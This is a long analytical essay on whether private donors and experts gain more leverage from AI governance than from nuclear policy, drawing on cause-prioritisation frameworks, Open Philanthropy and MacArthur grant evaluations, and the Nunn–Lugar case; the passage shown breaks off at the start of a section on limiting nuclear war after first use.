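# Whether AI governance offers private actors more leverage than nuclear policy

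## What leverage means and who decides in each field

People outside government try to lower the risk of a global catastrophe through both nuclear policy and AI governance. Nuclear policy here means decisions about the size, posture, use and control of nuclear arsenals. AI governance covers the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that determine how companies build advanced AI and how people use it. A foundation with a fixed budget, or an arms control specialist considering retraining, often has to choose between the two fields or at least decide which to favor.

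One common argument for choosing AI governance over nuclear policy is that outsiders can influence AI companies and a young policy field, while nuclear weapons belong to states with settled doctrine. Doctrine here means a government's standing view of what a technology is for and how to use and control it. Some people reply that effort on nuclear policy achieves just as much or more. Others accept that AI has the advantage now but expect it to fade as governments take over more of the decisions. The disagreement matters because problems can differ enormously in how much an extra person or dollar achieves. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that the choice of problem may be the biggest single factor in how much good a person does in a career.

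### Leverage and the size of a risk

Private actors here are donors, nonprofits, campaign groups, academics and individual experts outside government. AI companies and weapons contractors are also private, but in this debate they are mainly the targets that private actors try to influence. Leverage is how much a private actor can expect to reduce risk with one more unit of money or work.

An outsider may have less leverage over a large risk than over a smaller one that is easier to reduce. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and whose causes very few institutes study. But many scientists believe ageing is very hard to slow, which 80,000 Hours considers a strong reason against working on it now.

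The usual tool for keeping these things apart is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it from around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project to find promising causes for donors, and Owen Cotton-Barratt put it into quantitative form in late 2014:

good done per extra unit of effort = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional rise in effort) × (proportional rise in effort ÷ extra unit of effort)

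Scale, also called importance, is how much better the world would be if the problem went away. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives. This matters because one more dollar is a bigger proportional increase in a small field than in a large one. Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar or year of work. When that good is a lower chance of catastrophe, the product is leverage.

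A smaller risk can offer more leverage, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that solving problem A is worth 100 points and solving problem B is worth 10, and that the world spends $1 billion a year on A and $20 million on B. Suppose also that in both fields a 1% rise in spending solves 0.1% of the problem. An extra million dollars then raises spending on A by 0.1%, which solves 0.01% of the problem and gains 0.01 points. The same million raises spending on B by 5%, which solves 0.5% of the problem and gains 0.05 points, giving five times the leverage.

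Neglectedness is a reason to enter a field only if returns diminish, meaning that the people already there have done the easiest things first. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) make this condition explicit in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. Let X be progress on the problem and W the work done so far. If X = a log W, where a is a constant, then one more unit of work adds a/W, so a field with ten times as much work behind it yields a tenth as much per extra unit. If X instead rises in proportion to W, every unit adds the same amount, and neglectedness is no reason to prefer a field. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022) gives the example of a pile of trash in a backyard, where the cost of hauling trash away is roughly proportional to the amount hauled, however much has already gone. 80,000 Hours thinks logarithmic returns are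 the likeliest pattern for whole problem areas. Policy campaigns may not follow that pattern as closely, since a legislature can ignore a movement until it reaches a certain size, and returns would increase up to that point.

(MacAskill and his co-authors use the word "leverage" for something narrower, the ratio of progress at the current margin to the average progress per unit of work over the whole problem. High leverage in their sense means that easy tasks remain undone. The broader meaning, expected risk reduction per extra unit, is the one that matters for a donor's choice.)

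The framework is easy to misapply to these two fields. Much of the effort that affects a problem comes from organisations with other aims. Defence ministries spend money on preventing accidental launches, and AI companies spend money on making their products reliable. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, by groups that consciously work on the problem, and treats the rest as lowering tractability. An analyst can count either direct effort or all effort, but should use the same method for both fields. Counting government money on the nuclear side and only donations on the AI side would make AI look neglected for no good reason. This choice matters because 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* estimates that philanthropy provides only about 3% of total spending on reducing nuclear risk. Narrowly defined problems also tend to score better than broad ones, so it would be unfair to compare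 one promising part of AI governance, such as the testing rules of a few companies, with nuclear policy as a whole.

Scale is also hard to compare because it depends on which harm one counts. In the same profile, 80,000 Hours puts the chance of some nuclear war in the next hundred years at roughly 20–50%, and the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at around 0.01%. A donor who cares mainly about human extinction could rank the two fields differently from one who cares mainly about the deaths of millions, even if they agreed on every fact about influence.

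### Who decides about nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the yearbook published by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. Russia and the United States own about 83% of the usable warheads.

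In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask military leaders for advice but does not need their agreement or that of Congress, and neither can overrule the order. Officers may question whether an order is legal, though the Service expects such questions to lead to consultation and changes more often than to refusal. If Russian missiles were on their way, the president might have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose a response, possibly from a book of prepared war plans. Donors and think tanks have no influence in those minutes. Outsiders can only hope to affect decisions made years earlier, including those about the options in the book, the weapons available and the rules on when to use them.

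The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's sole authority over nuclear use to a 1948 National Security Council paper and attributes it largely to policy tradition, while the Congressional Research Service describes it as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The difference matters to reformers because a tradition is easier to change than a constitution. The Defense Department's 2024 report on employment strategy reaffirmed sole authority, and members of Congress introduced several bills in 2025 to restrict first use. A poll that the Federation cites found 61% of Americans somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority, but public unease has evidently not been enough to change it.

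Other nuclear states distribute the decision differently. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan and Israel tend towards collective decisions under a prime minister, while France and Russia are closer to the American model. Sources differ somewhat on Russia. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* reports that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the codes, in a system meant to stop any one person from launching. Little is public about China, where the authority may lie with the Central Military Commission or with its chair, who is the country's president.

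Other parts of nuclear policy involve more people than launch authority does. The Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for warheads, together run the modernisation of American nuclear forces (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Contractors build what these agencies order. Congress authorises and funds the programmes and holds hearings, the executive branch negotiates agreements with other states, and the Senate must consent before the United States ratifies a treaty. Outside experts can brief people involved in each of these steps.

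Agreements also need a foreign government's consent. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes what followed. The United States proposed missile launch notifications and crisis communication among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and in May the State Department reported that its proposals had not yet gained consensus. Washington wants China in any arms control deal, Russia is interested in including Britain and France, and China has declined nuclear talks in the past, saying its arsenal is smaller. Still, on November 19, 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders announced that they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. A private actor who persuades Washington may therefore have secured only one of the consents an agreement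 requires, although a government can still change its own posture or procedures without foreign consent.

### Who decides about frontier AI

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Their managers decide how large a model to train, which dangers to test for and whether to release the result, within the limits of the law and what investors will fund. Weapons contractors have no equivalent power, because they cannot decide on their own to deploy or retire a warhead.

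Firms took this position early. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two. The count is three years old and includes models that weren't at the frontier, but the gap is so wide that these limitations hardly affect the general point.

Governments regulate these companies, as the European Union does through its AI Act. They also buy AI for their armed forces and civilian agencies, and they supply or withhold some of what the companies need. The clearest case is American export controls on advanced chips. A private actor can therefore approach a company directly, or go to an official who writes its rules, signs its contracts or controls its inputs.

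Having many decision-makers to approach also has a drawback. An order from the US president governs the whole American arsenal, whereas a safety rule at one AI company governs only that company's models. Klyman and Piliero stress how diffuse the industry is, noting that many models just one generation behind the leaders are free to download and that users can cheaply remove the safeguards by further training. Campaigners may find a frontier company far easier to persuade than a president and still reduce the total risk by less, if competitors carry on as before. How much less depends on whether the worst dangers come from the few frontier models or the many behind them.

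### What the nuclear analogy says about influence

Scholars have compared AI and nuclear technology for years, mostly to find out which nuclear institutions might serve as models for AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cite broad similarities: both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and harmful uses, matter to the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. These similarities explain why governments would want control of AI, but they do not show whether an outsider can affect what governments or companies then do.

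The differences bear more directly on private actors' influence. Private industry dominates AI, while states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Compliance is hard to check in AI because it is software and changes quickly. A private actor who gets a promise from a company may therefore struggle to find out whether the company is keeping it. The world also has no agreed view of AI's dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials who have not made up their minds may listen to an outside expert, but they have less reason to act on the advice.

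The works on the early years of nuclear policy come closest to testing the claim that young fields are easier to influence. Hatz cites Grace's 2015 study of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who urged colleagues to keep fission research secret and alerted policymakers to the danger before the bomb existed. Grace judged his success limited or ambiguous at best. In a 2021 study that Hatz also covers, Zaidi and Dafoe write that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive, including international control of all dangerous nuclear activity. The Baruch Plan, which would have set up such control, failed amid the tensions of the early Cold War. Governments listened to outsiders while the field was young, but the outsiders did not get the outcome they wanted. This is one historical case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying on a sample of one.

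Several of the reviewed works look for leverage in hardware and treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium. A few firms dominate the supply: Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes them, and ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines TSMC relies on. If the parallel holds, influence over these firms and the governments that license their exports would reach nearly everyone who trains large models. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, disputes the parallel on the grounds that smugglers already move restricted chips, Chinese firms may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware. These objections count more against permanent control of the technology than against a useful delay in its spread.

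Hatz concludes that the analogy is valuable even where the two fields differ, because it is also useful to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The review included only studies that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, which probably favours that conclusion. Its list of structural differences is more reliable, because critics of the analogy name most of the same ones.

### Four comparisons and the question of duration

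Most of the debate over leverage compares the two fields on four points: how settled doctrine is, and so how much room is left for a new argument; whether companies yield to outside pressure, and whether it matters when they do; how large the existing policy communities are; and how readily governments listen to people they do not employ. The size of the policy communities affects neglectedness, and the other three points mainly affect tractability.

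Any of the answers could change within a few years, so it also matters how long an advantage lasts and how long the gains from it last. To assess the gains, MacAskill and colleagues factor the value of a change into its significance (value per unit of time), its persistence (how long the new state of affairs lasts) and its contingency (the share of that time due to the actor). Suppose a campaign gets an AI safety law passed that stays in force for ten years, and the same law would otherwise have passed two years later. Persistence is ten years and contingency is 0.2, so the campaigners can take credit for two years of the law's value.

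Nuclear agreements can lapse, as New START did, but a company's promise can lapse sooner, because the company may drop it when a competitor pulls ahead or a government may take over the decision. A government that takes over could also keep the promise in force by writing it into law.

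## The case that AI gives private actors more leverage

Many of the people who make this case belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Its donors have funded work on both AI and nuclear weapons, so for them the comparison is a practical one. No single text sets out the whole argument. Pieced together from forum posts and grant write-ups, it has five premises:

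1. Few people decide how companies build frontier AI, and outsiders can reach them.
2. Those people have discretion. They can change how they test or release a model without waiting for a legislature or a foreign government.
3. Governments and companies are still writing the rules, so a good proposal can still shape them.
4. Few established organisations work on the problem, so a newcomer's effort adds a lot.
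5. In nuclear policy, half of any bargain lies with foreign militaries, which outsiders cannot reach.

### Access to the people who decide

The plainest statement of premises 1 and 5 is an answer on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rockwell (2023), in *Nuclear safety/security*, asked why the movement gave nuclear risk less attention than AI or biosecurity. Jackson Wagner replied on 30 August 2023 that the president and the military establishment decide much of American nuclear policy and would be hard for the movement to influence. He thought the military establishments of Russia, China and India would be harder still. But he noted that the top AI labs were in the San Francisco Bay Area, where their researchers went to some of the same social events as local effective altruists. Wagner placed biosecurity in between, because it is partly an academic field that people can influence through papers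 and conferences.

Wagner gave other reasons too, including that nuclear war seems less likely than advanced AI to kill everyone. But he guessed that the biggest immediate obstacle was not knowing anyone at US Strategic Command or in China's rocket force.

He also wrote that he knew no nuclear specialists in the movement and had just thought these reasons up, so his answer is better evidence of how people in the movement reason than of how nuclear policy works. He acknowledged, against his own argument, that the movement might have built more influence over nuclear policy if it had prioritized it from the start. Contacts are partly the result of earlier effort. A former arms control negotiator may know several people at Strategic Command and nobody at OpenAI, and for that person premise 1 favors nuclear policy.

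Donors have had stronger forms of access than meeting researchers socially. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaker close to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. According to a passage from the grant write-up, which a reader quoted in a comment on Hoffman (2017), *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the money. No donor could get a comparable seat at Strategic Command. How a seat, or any other kind of pressure, affects a company's decisions is a separate question.

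### What Open Philanthropy found in 2015

Two years before its OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy published *Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2015), which it calls a shallow investigation, a brief look to help decide which areas deserve more study. Its staff talked to 12 people who knew the field, many of whom ran or funded nuclear organisations, and concluded that almost any progress requires a government to make a change or refrain from one. Donors therefore work indirectly, by paying for policy analysis, graduate training, advocacy or Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts and officials from different states).

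Interviewees saw little room for more donors in work to reduce the American and Russian arsenals, by far the largest, and consultants who had surveyed the field for other funders agreed. Open Philanthropy added that the two stockpiles had fallen steadily since the Cold War and might go on falling without extra philanthropy. The world total did fall by about another quarter, but New START has since lapsed, so past decline is a less reliable guide to future reductions than it was in 2015. South Asia, where interviewees thought nuclear war most likely, already had many university programmes and unofficial dialogues.

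One interviewee, Carl Robichaud, then managed nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, one of the two largest foundations in the field. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014* (2014), he effectively concedes premise 5. He said that President Obama wanted fewer weapons and a lower state of alert, but that this wasn't feasible unless Russia did the same, and that even the best American campaign would not persuade President Putin. Robichaud's view is more credible than Wagner's because he made his living from nuclear philanthropy and had every reason to play this obstacle down.

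Some nuclear work doesn't need a bargain, however. Robichaud himself pointed to American decisions about buying new submarines and bombers, which were getting little public attention. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works mainly on securing nuclear material, told Open Philanthropy about a project to return poorly secured material from Serbia to Russia. By her account, it led to an American government programme that spent billions of dollars on similar projects. In the forum thread that Wagner answered, Denkenberger, a commenter who works on nuclear risk, argued for preparing to survive a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. This preparation doesn't require the military's consent, although it isn't nuclear policy in the strict sense.

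The interviewees also differed on whether public campaigns work. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Robert Einhorn, November 10, 2014* (2014), Einhorn, an arms control specialist at the Brookings Institution, called the record of grassroots advocacy mixed at best. His example was the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected during the Clinton presidency despite public support. Robichaud thought public engagement was integral to the success of New START, and he wanted organisations to keep the capacity to campaign when the right moment came.

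Einhorn and Robichaud were interviewed separately, and their views are closer than they look. Einhorn conceded that the disarmament movements of the early 1980s may have helped bring the Reagan administration to negotiate. He put more faith in reaching officials and lawmakers directly, and cited a 2007 newspaper article in which Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn called for nuclear disarmament. In Robichaud's account, New START's supporters also won endorsements from eminent defence figures, as well as public backing. Both interviewees' main examples concern votes in the US Senate, and neither is evidence of what a campaign can do about a president's war plans or a foreign arsenal.

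Open Philanthropy's investigation found two gaps in nuclear policy that donors could help fill, advocacy in the United States and policy work in other countries. The foreign gap was larger, but an American foundation would find it harder to fill because it would lack local knowledge and people there to monitor its grants. The investigation supports premise 5 for Russian arms reductions but is much less discouraging about the rest of nuclear policy.

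### MacArthur's $100 million programme

Spending a large sum and observing the results would test private leverage over nuclear policy better than a dozen interviews, and the MacArthur Foundation came close to doing this. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation gave $100 million between 2015 and 2020 through a programme meant to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials of nuclear weapons, and eliminate the stockpiles.

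MacArthur hired the consultancy ORS Impact to judge the results. Its *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) covers 228 grants to 88 organisations. Based on progress so far, the evaluators saw no clear likelihood of reaching either of the programme's goals, which were a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. Grantees had produced credible proposals, got them to senior congressional staff and helped to keep talks between governments going. They had also contributed to some national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina. But the United States had meanwhile left the Iran nuclear deal and two arms control treaties with Russia, and most of the gains on treaties and diplomacy only slowed the decline. ORS Impact attributed this partly to the limited role of civil society, which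 can offer advice and host discussions but cannot supply political will at the top of a government.

Christian Ruhl, who works on nuclear risk at the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, objects to treating this as a verdict on nuclear philanthropy. In a comment on *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* (Todd, 2024), he wrote that the evaluators had judged only one strategy, a bet on weapons-usable material that was badly timed because Trump withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018. He added that they had not judged MacArthur's earlier decades of grants, some of which supported the work behind the Nunn–Lugar programme to dismantle Soviet weapons. MacArthur itself warns that applying the findings to the wider field misuses them.

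Ruhl is right that the evaluation doesn't cover the field, but he makes the strategy sound narrower than it was. Its grants also dealt with Congress, American weapons policy, relations with Russia, Iran and North Korea. ORS Impact offered several possible explanations for the disappointing progress, including a hostile political climate and gaps in the strategy's logic.

The bad timing is also only a partial excuse, because donors can't choose who is president, and those who commit money for a decade should expect both presidents who support nuclear agreements and presidents who don't. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) defends the nuclear community's record by citing New START, the Iran deal and the Nuclear Security Summits, at which governments agreed to secure or give up nuclear material. All three date from the Obama years. The United States abandoned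 the Iran deal three years after agreeing to it, and New START is no longer in force. This suggests that outsiders can help a willing president reach an agreement but have trouble protecting it from a later president who opposes it.

People disagree about why MacArthur then left the field. As Ruhl understands it, internal politics and shifting priorities drove the decision, not impact. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that Valerie Chang, who headed the nuclear team, gave the missing line of sight as the reason when MacArthur announced the programme's end. Hers is the first-hand account, though an institution can have more reasons than it announces. Under Todd's post, a commenter from SoGive, another group that advises donors, recalled asking experts about the departure in 2020. Most wanted new donors to fill the gap, but several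 of them worked for organisations that depended on such donors. A minority thought MacArthur had seen too little impact for its money.

Another weakness of the evaluation as a comparison with AI is that MacArthur set its grantees a very demanding standard, a global agreement within about fifteen years of the programme's start. Grantees in AI governance might fail a test like that too. The evaluation is good evidence that $100 million could not buy a turnaround in nuclear diplomacy in those years, but it can't show that the same money would have achieved more in AI governance.

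### Whether success would help

Influence over a decision is useful only if the donor knows which decision to ask for. Wagner saw this as another weakness of nuclear policy, because many activists want smaller arsenals but experts are unsure what unilateral cuts would do. America's land-based missiles sit in silos that an attacker would have to use many warheads to destroy. If the United States scrapped the missiles, those warheads might fall on other targets and do more damage. The case for missile defence is similarly unclear. Open Philanthropy explained in its 2015 investigation that an effective shield would raise the number of weapons that Russia or China needs to be sure of retaliating. *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* reports that effective altruists are unsure even what broad aims nuclear work should have.

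Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, described the same doubt about AI around the end of 2020 and called it "sign uncertainty". Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics less zero-sum, or leave too little time to prepare safeguards. Muehlhauser wrote that this doubt often lowered a goal's expected value so much that Open Philanthropy did not prioritise it.

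A simple formula shows how much this matters to leverage. Let q be the chance that a campaign changes a decision, and p the chance that the change lowers risk. Suppose that the change moves risk by the same amount x whether it helps or harms. Then:

expected reduction in risk = q × (2p − 1) × x

If a campaign's success would do either x amount of good or an equal amount of harm, an AI campaign with a 20% chance of success, whose organisers are 60% sure that success would help, has an expected benefit of 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) × x, or 0.04x. A nuclear campaign with a 5% chance of success, whose organisers are 90% sure, has an expected benefit of 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.1) × x, which is also 0.04x. In this invented example, the AI organisers have four times the influence but the same expected benefit, because they are much less sure what to ask for.

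Muehlhauser returned to the problem in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), after spending hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field. He reported very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether slower AI progress would be safer, and thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier. Since about 2015, his team had also struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as fast as it wanted. Much of its funding went to research to clarify the goals, and to training and support for people who might later have influence. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it means that one of the funders best placed to use premise 1 was largely saving its influence for later.

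Wagner believed that uncertainty about whether an action would help or harm was even more common in nuclear policy than in AI. He offered this as an impression, while Muehlhauser's view comes from years of making grants, so this uncertainty gives AI no clear advantage. It also varies within each field. Few people would argue that locking up loose plutonium makes the world more dangerous, and Muehlhauser counted certain lines of technical safety research among the few AI goals clearly worth pursuing. A donor in either field can avoid much of the uncertainty by choosing goals like these.

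### Premises that depend on their date

Premise 4, "few incumbents", has weakened considerably since 2016, more than any other premise. Karnofsky rated AI highly neglected that year, when he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make it a major priority. By May 2024, Todd counted AI safety among causes that received hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy, while he put nuclear security at about $30 million a year after MacArthur's exit. The ranking by yearly donations had reversed. Todd still thought AI was more neglected in another sense, because it is a very new field and nuclear policy has decades of accumulated work. If returns are logarithmic, that accumulated total is the right measure, and it changes more slowly than annual budgets do.

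Premise 1 also holds only for particular years. The OpenAI board seat came with a grant of $10 million a year to a young nonprofit, and a donor could hardly expect such terms from a leading AI company now. The people worth knowing change too. In his 2021 post, Muehlhauser tried to guess who would make the most important decisions during an "AI crunch time", a period of perhaps 2 to 15 years that he thought would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, if it came this century. He named technology and security policymakers in the United States, China and a few other places, then companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps some chip firms. His examples of companies with such resources were Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and he did not mention OpenAI or Anthropic. If he was right about the security policymakers, friendships with lab researchers will be least useful during crunch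 time, when the most important decisions are made.

Premises 2 and 3 are true only while governments leave the main decisions to companies and have not settled the rules. Advocates who get binding rules passed help end that period.

Premise 5 has changed least. Robichaud's point about Russia in 2014 would apply today to any treaty that needs Moscow's signature, whether or not it concerns nuclear weapons. If the safety of advanced AI comes to depend on an agreement between Washington and Beijing, that agreement will also depend on Chinese officials whom a donor in San Francisco has never met.

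## The case that nuclear policy gives as much leverage or more

People who think nuclear policy offers as much leverage as AI governance, or more, argue that state control of nuclear weapons allows a small grant to have a large effect, whereas the case for AI treats that control as an obstacle to outsiders. Governments have enormous defence budgets, and few people decide how to spend the nuclear portion. A donor or expert who changes one of those decisions can redirect far more money than any foundation has.

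The fullest version of the argument is Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors that Christian Ruhl wrote in 2023. Carl Robichaud, who in 2014 was very doubtful about influencing Russia, now runs the nuclear programme at Longview Philanthropy, which also advises donors. 80,000 Hours makes the case to people choosing careers, and thinks only several hundred people really contribute to decisions affecting the risk of nuclear war. Ruhl has said that he wouldn't argue for giving nuclear security more money than work on transformative technologies. He and the others instead defend the value of an additional dollar or person in nuclear policy.

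### A small circle and a large budget

Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes the people who shape nuclear policy as "a small circle of decision-makers and the people who advise them". To reach them, the fund pays for research that officials can use as soon as a political opportunity arises, unofficial dialogues that continue when diplomacy between major powers has frozen, and training that prepares technical experts for government jobs.

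Policy development, advanced training, advocacy and unofficial dialogue cost little compared with weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration alone asked Congress for $12.6 billion for 2016, according to Open Philanthropy, which also understood that the American government did little to support such work. A foundation can therefore pay for a good part of the outside thinking about how the government should spend billions.

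The claim that state budgets multiply small grants can be written as:

multiplier = (public money redirected × share of the credit) ÷ private money spent

This measures money moved, which isn't the same as risk reduced. Frontier AI companies also have large budgets, and a donor who persuades one to test its models more thoroughly may redirect many times what the campaign cost. Unlike a company, a state can pass a law that applies to a whole arsenal or programme and may last for decades.

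### How foundation money led to the Nunn–Lugar Act

The best-documented example is the American programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Foundations had spent years laying the groundwork. In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation, led by David Hamburg, started a programme on avoiding nuclear war and brought American and Soviet scholars together. MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution between 1984 and 1989, the last for $5 million. In *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a case study commissioned by Open Philanthropy when it had a different name, Soskis (2013) traces how this work reached Congress.

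Soon after a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed in August 1991, Senator Sam Nunn met him in Moscow and came home worried that the Soviet state might lose control of its nuclear weapons. Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed a package of humanitarian aid and help with storing and dismantling weapons. Their colleagues didn't want to vote for aid to the Soviet Union, the White House gave little support, and the two men withdrew the proposal on 13 November.

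Six days later Hamburg brought Nunn and a Republican senator, Richard Lugar, together with three researchers whose work the foundations had funded. One of them, Ashton Carter of Harvard, had just led a study of the Soviet arsenal. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* warned that political breakdown could put Soviet weapons, nuclear material or know-how into dangerous hands. Carter briefed the senators, then stayed to draft a bill with three of their aides. Two days later he gave the same briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate passed the bill 86 to 8 before the end of the month, and President Bush signed it on 12 December.

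By 2009 the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines. Open Philanthropy calculates that the warheads equalled about 15% of the combined American and Soviet stockpiles of 1991. All of them were Soviet, so they made up about a quarter of the Soviet stockpile.

Founders Pledge uses this history to put a number on the multiplier. It estimates that philanthropists spent $5–10 million on the work behind the act, and that the American government spent over $5 billion on the programme between 1992 and 2005. Taking the higher figure for private spending and giving the foundations 10% of the credit:

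(0.10 × $5 billion) ÷ $10 million = 50

On the same assumptions, each million dollars of philanthropy destroyed about 75 warheads.

Ruhl acknowledges that the 10% is a subjective guess. The best evidence for a figure like this is that one proposal failed and a bill with many of the same provisions passed a few weeks later. Several senators changed their minds in between, and Soskis thinks Carter's study played a major role. But Lugar had also made the effort bipartisan, and Soviet officials and scholars had come to Washington to ask for help. Sara Kutchesfahani, whose dissertation is one of Soskis's main sources, credits these visitors more than anyone else with conveying the sense of crisis. Carter later recalled that some of the senators at the breakfast had motives besides concern about loose nuclear weapons.

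Nunn was also looking for a policy before he saw the study. A former member of Carter's Harvard group, later a senior official, told Kutchesfahani that Congress might have lacked the content for a law without the research, and that the researchers could never have made law without the senators. If both were necessary, a donor learns little from dividing the credit into percentages that add up to 100, and more from asking what would have happened without the grants.

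The answers to that question are fairly close. Soskis thinks Nunn might have got a similar bill through by himself, but almost certainly not as fast. Robichaud told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that without philanthropy the programme would have come much later, if at all. If the foundations brought it forward by one year, and the 14 years from 1992 to 2005 were equally valuable, the foundations deserve a fourteenth of the credit, about 7%, and the multiplier is 36. If they saved only three months, the multiplier is about 9. Early months were probably worth more than later ones, though, because the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 and left nuclear weapons in four countries.

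The cost is also uncertain. An estimate of $5–10 million can hardly include everything foundations spent in the 1980s to build the network Hamburg drew on. If the full cost was $50 million, a 10% share of the credit gives a multiplier of 10, which would still be very good for a grant.

The warhead count deserves less weight. The American stockpile fell from 19,008 in 1991 to about 4,760 in 2014 without any foreign aid, so Russia might have retired many of its weapons anyway. The programme more clearly affected where the warheads and material were, and who guarded them, while a state was collapsing. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all gave up the weapons on their soil, but even this has critics, and in 2023 Bill Clinton said he felt terrible about having persuaded Ukraine to do so. However, Ukraine lacked the resources to maintain the weapons, and keeping them might have brought a conflict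 with Russia sooner.

### The removal from Serbia

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's project in Serbia gave the American government an example to follow. The government helped the nonprofit return nuclear material from the Vinča institute, near Belgrade, and then spent billions on similar projects through a new Global Threat Reduction Initiative. After a successful removal, officials can ask for money to repeat a project that has already worked rather than to try an untested one.

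There is much less evidence for this case than for Nunn–Lugar. The claim that the Serbian project led to the larger programme comes from Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which would get the credit. American officials had helped with the removal, so some of them evidently wanted this kind of work already. Without an estimate of what they would have done otherwise, we can't calculate how much of the billions in later spending resulted from the project. The case also isn't independent of Nunn–Lugar, because Nunn co-founded the Initiative in 2001 after leaving the Senate. A donor without the help of a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee might find the project's success harder to repeat.

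### Two officials and the war plan

In 1981, two young Defense Department staffers, Franklin Miller and Gil Klinger, got the job of reviewing American nuclear doctrine. They found that the war plans called for destroying as many targets as possible, as quickly as possible, even though the official guidance called for some restraint in choosing targets. With the backing of Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, they rewrote the top-level guidance. Seven years later Miller, by then a deputy assistant secretary, reviewed the targeting again. He found so much duplication that he thought the United States could halve the number of strategic weapons it supposedly required.

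A president under attack would choose from plans like these in a few minutes, so Miller and Klinger had influence over the decision that outsiders can usually affect least. Miller's work probably also contributed to the arms reductions of the 1990s, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the end of the Cold War.

But they were government employees, not outsiders. Longview answers that outsiders can help put such people in place. The Nunn–Lugar programme offers good evidence for this. Carter became the assistant secretary of defence responsible for the programme, and William Perry, another researcher at Hamburg's meeting, became defence secretary. Laura Holgate, who had worked on the Harvard study, joined the Pentagon in 1993 to help carry out the programme.

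Someone choosing a career is still a private actor when they decide to join the government. Their prospects of influence are worse than Miller's example suggests, because most staffers never rewrite a war plan, and even Miller needed a sympathetic secretary. A donor estimating the benefit of funding training has to allow for trainees who leave the field or never get near a decision.

### Limiting a nuclear war after it begins

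Ruhl's most distinctive argument concerns work to the "right of boom", where the boom is the first use of a nuclear weapon on a timeline of a nuclear war. Arms control and most disarmament work fall to the left because they aim to prevent that first use. Work to the right includes efforts to stop a limited war from growing, hotlines for negotiating an end to it, and civil defence and food supplies for the survivors.

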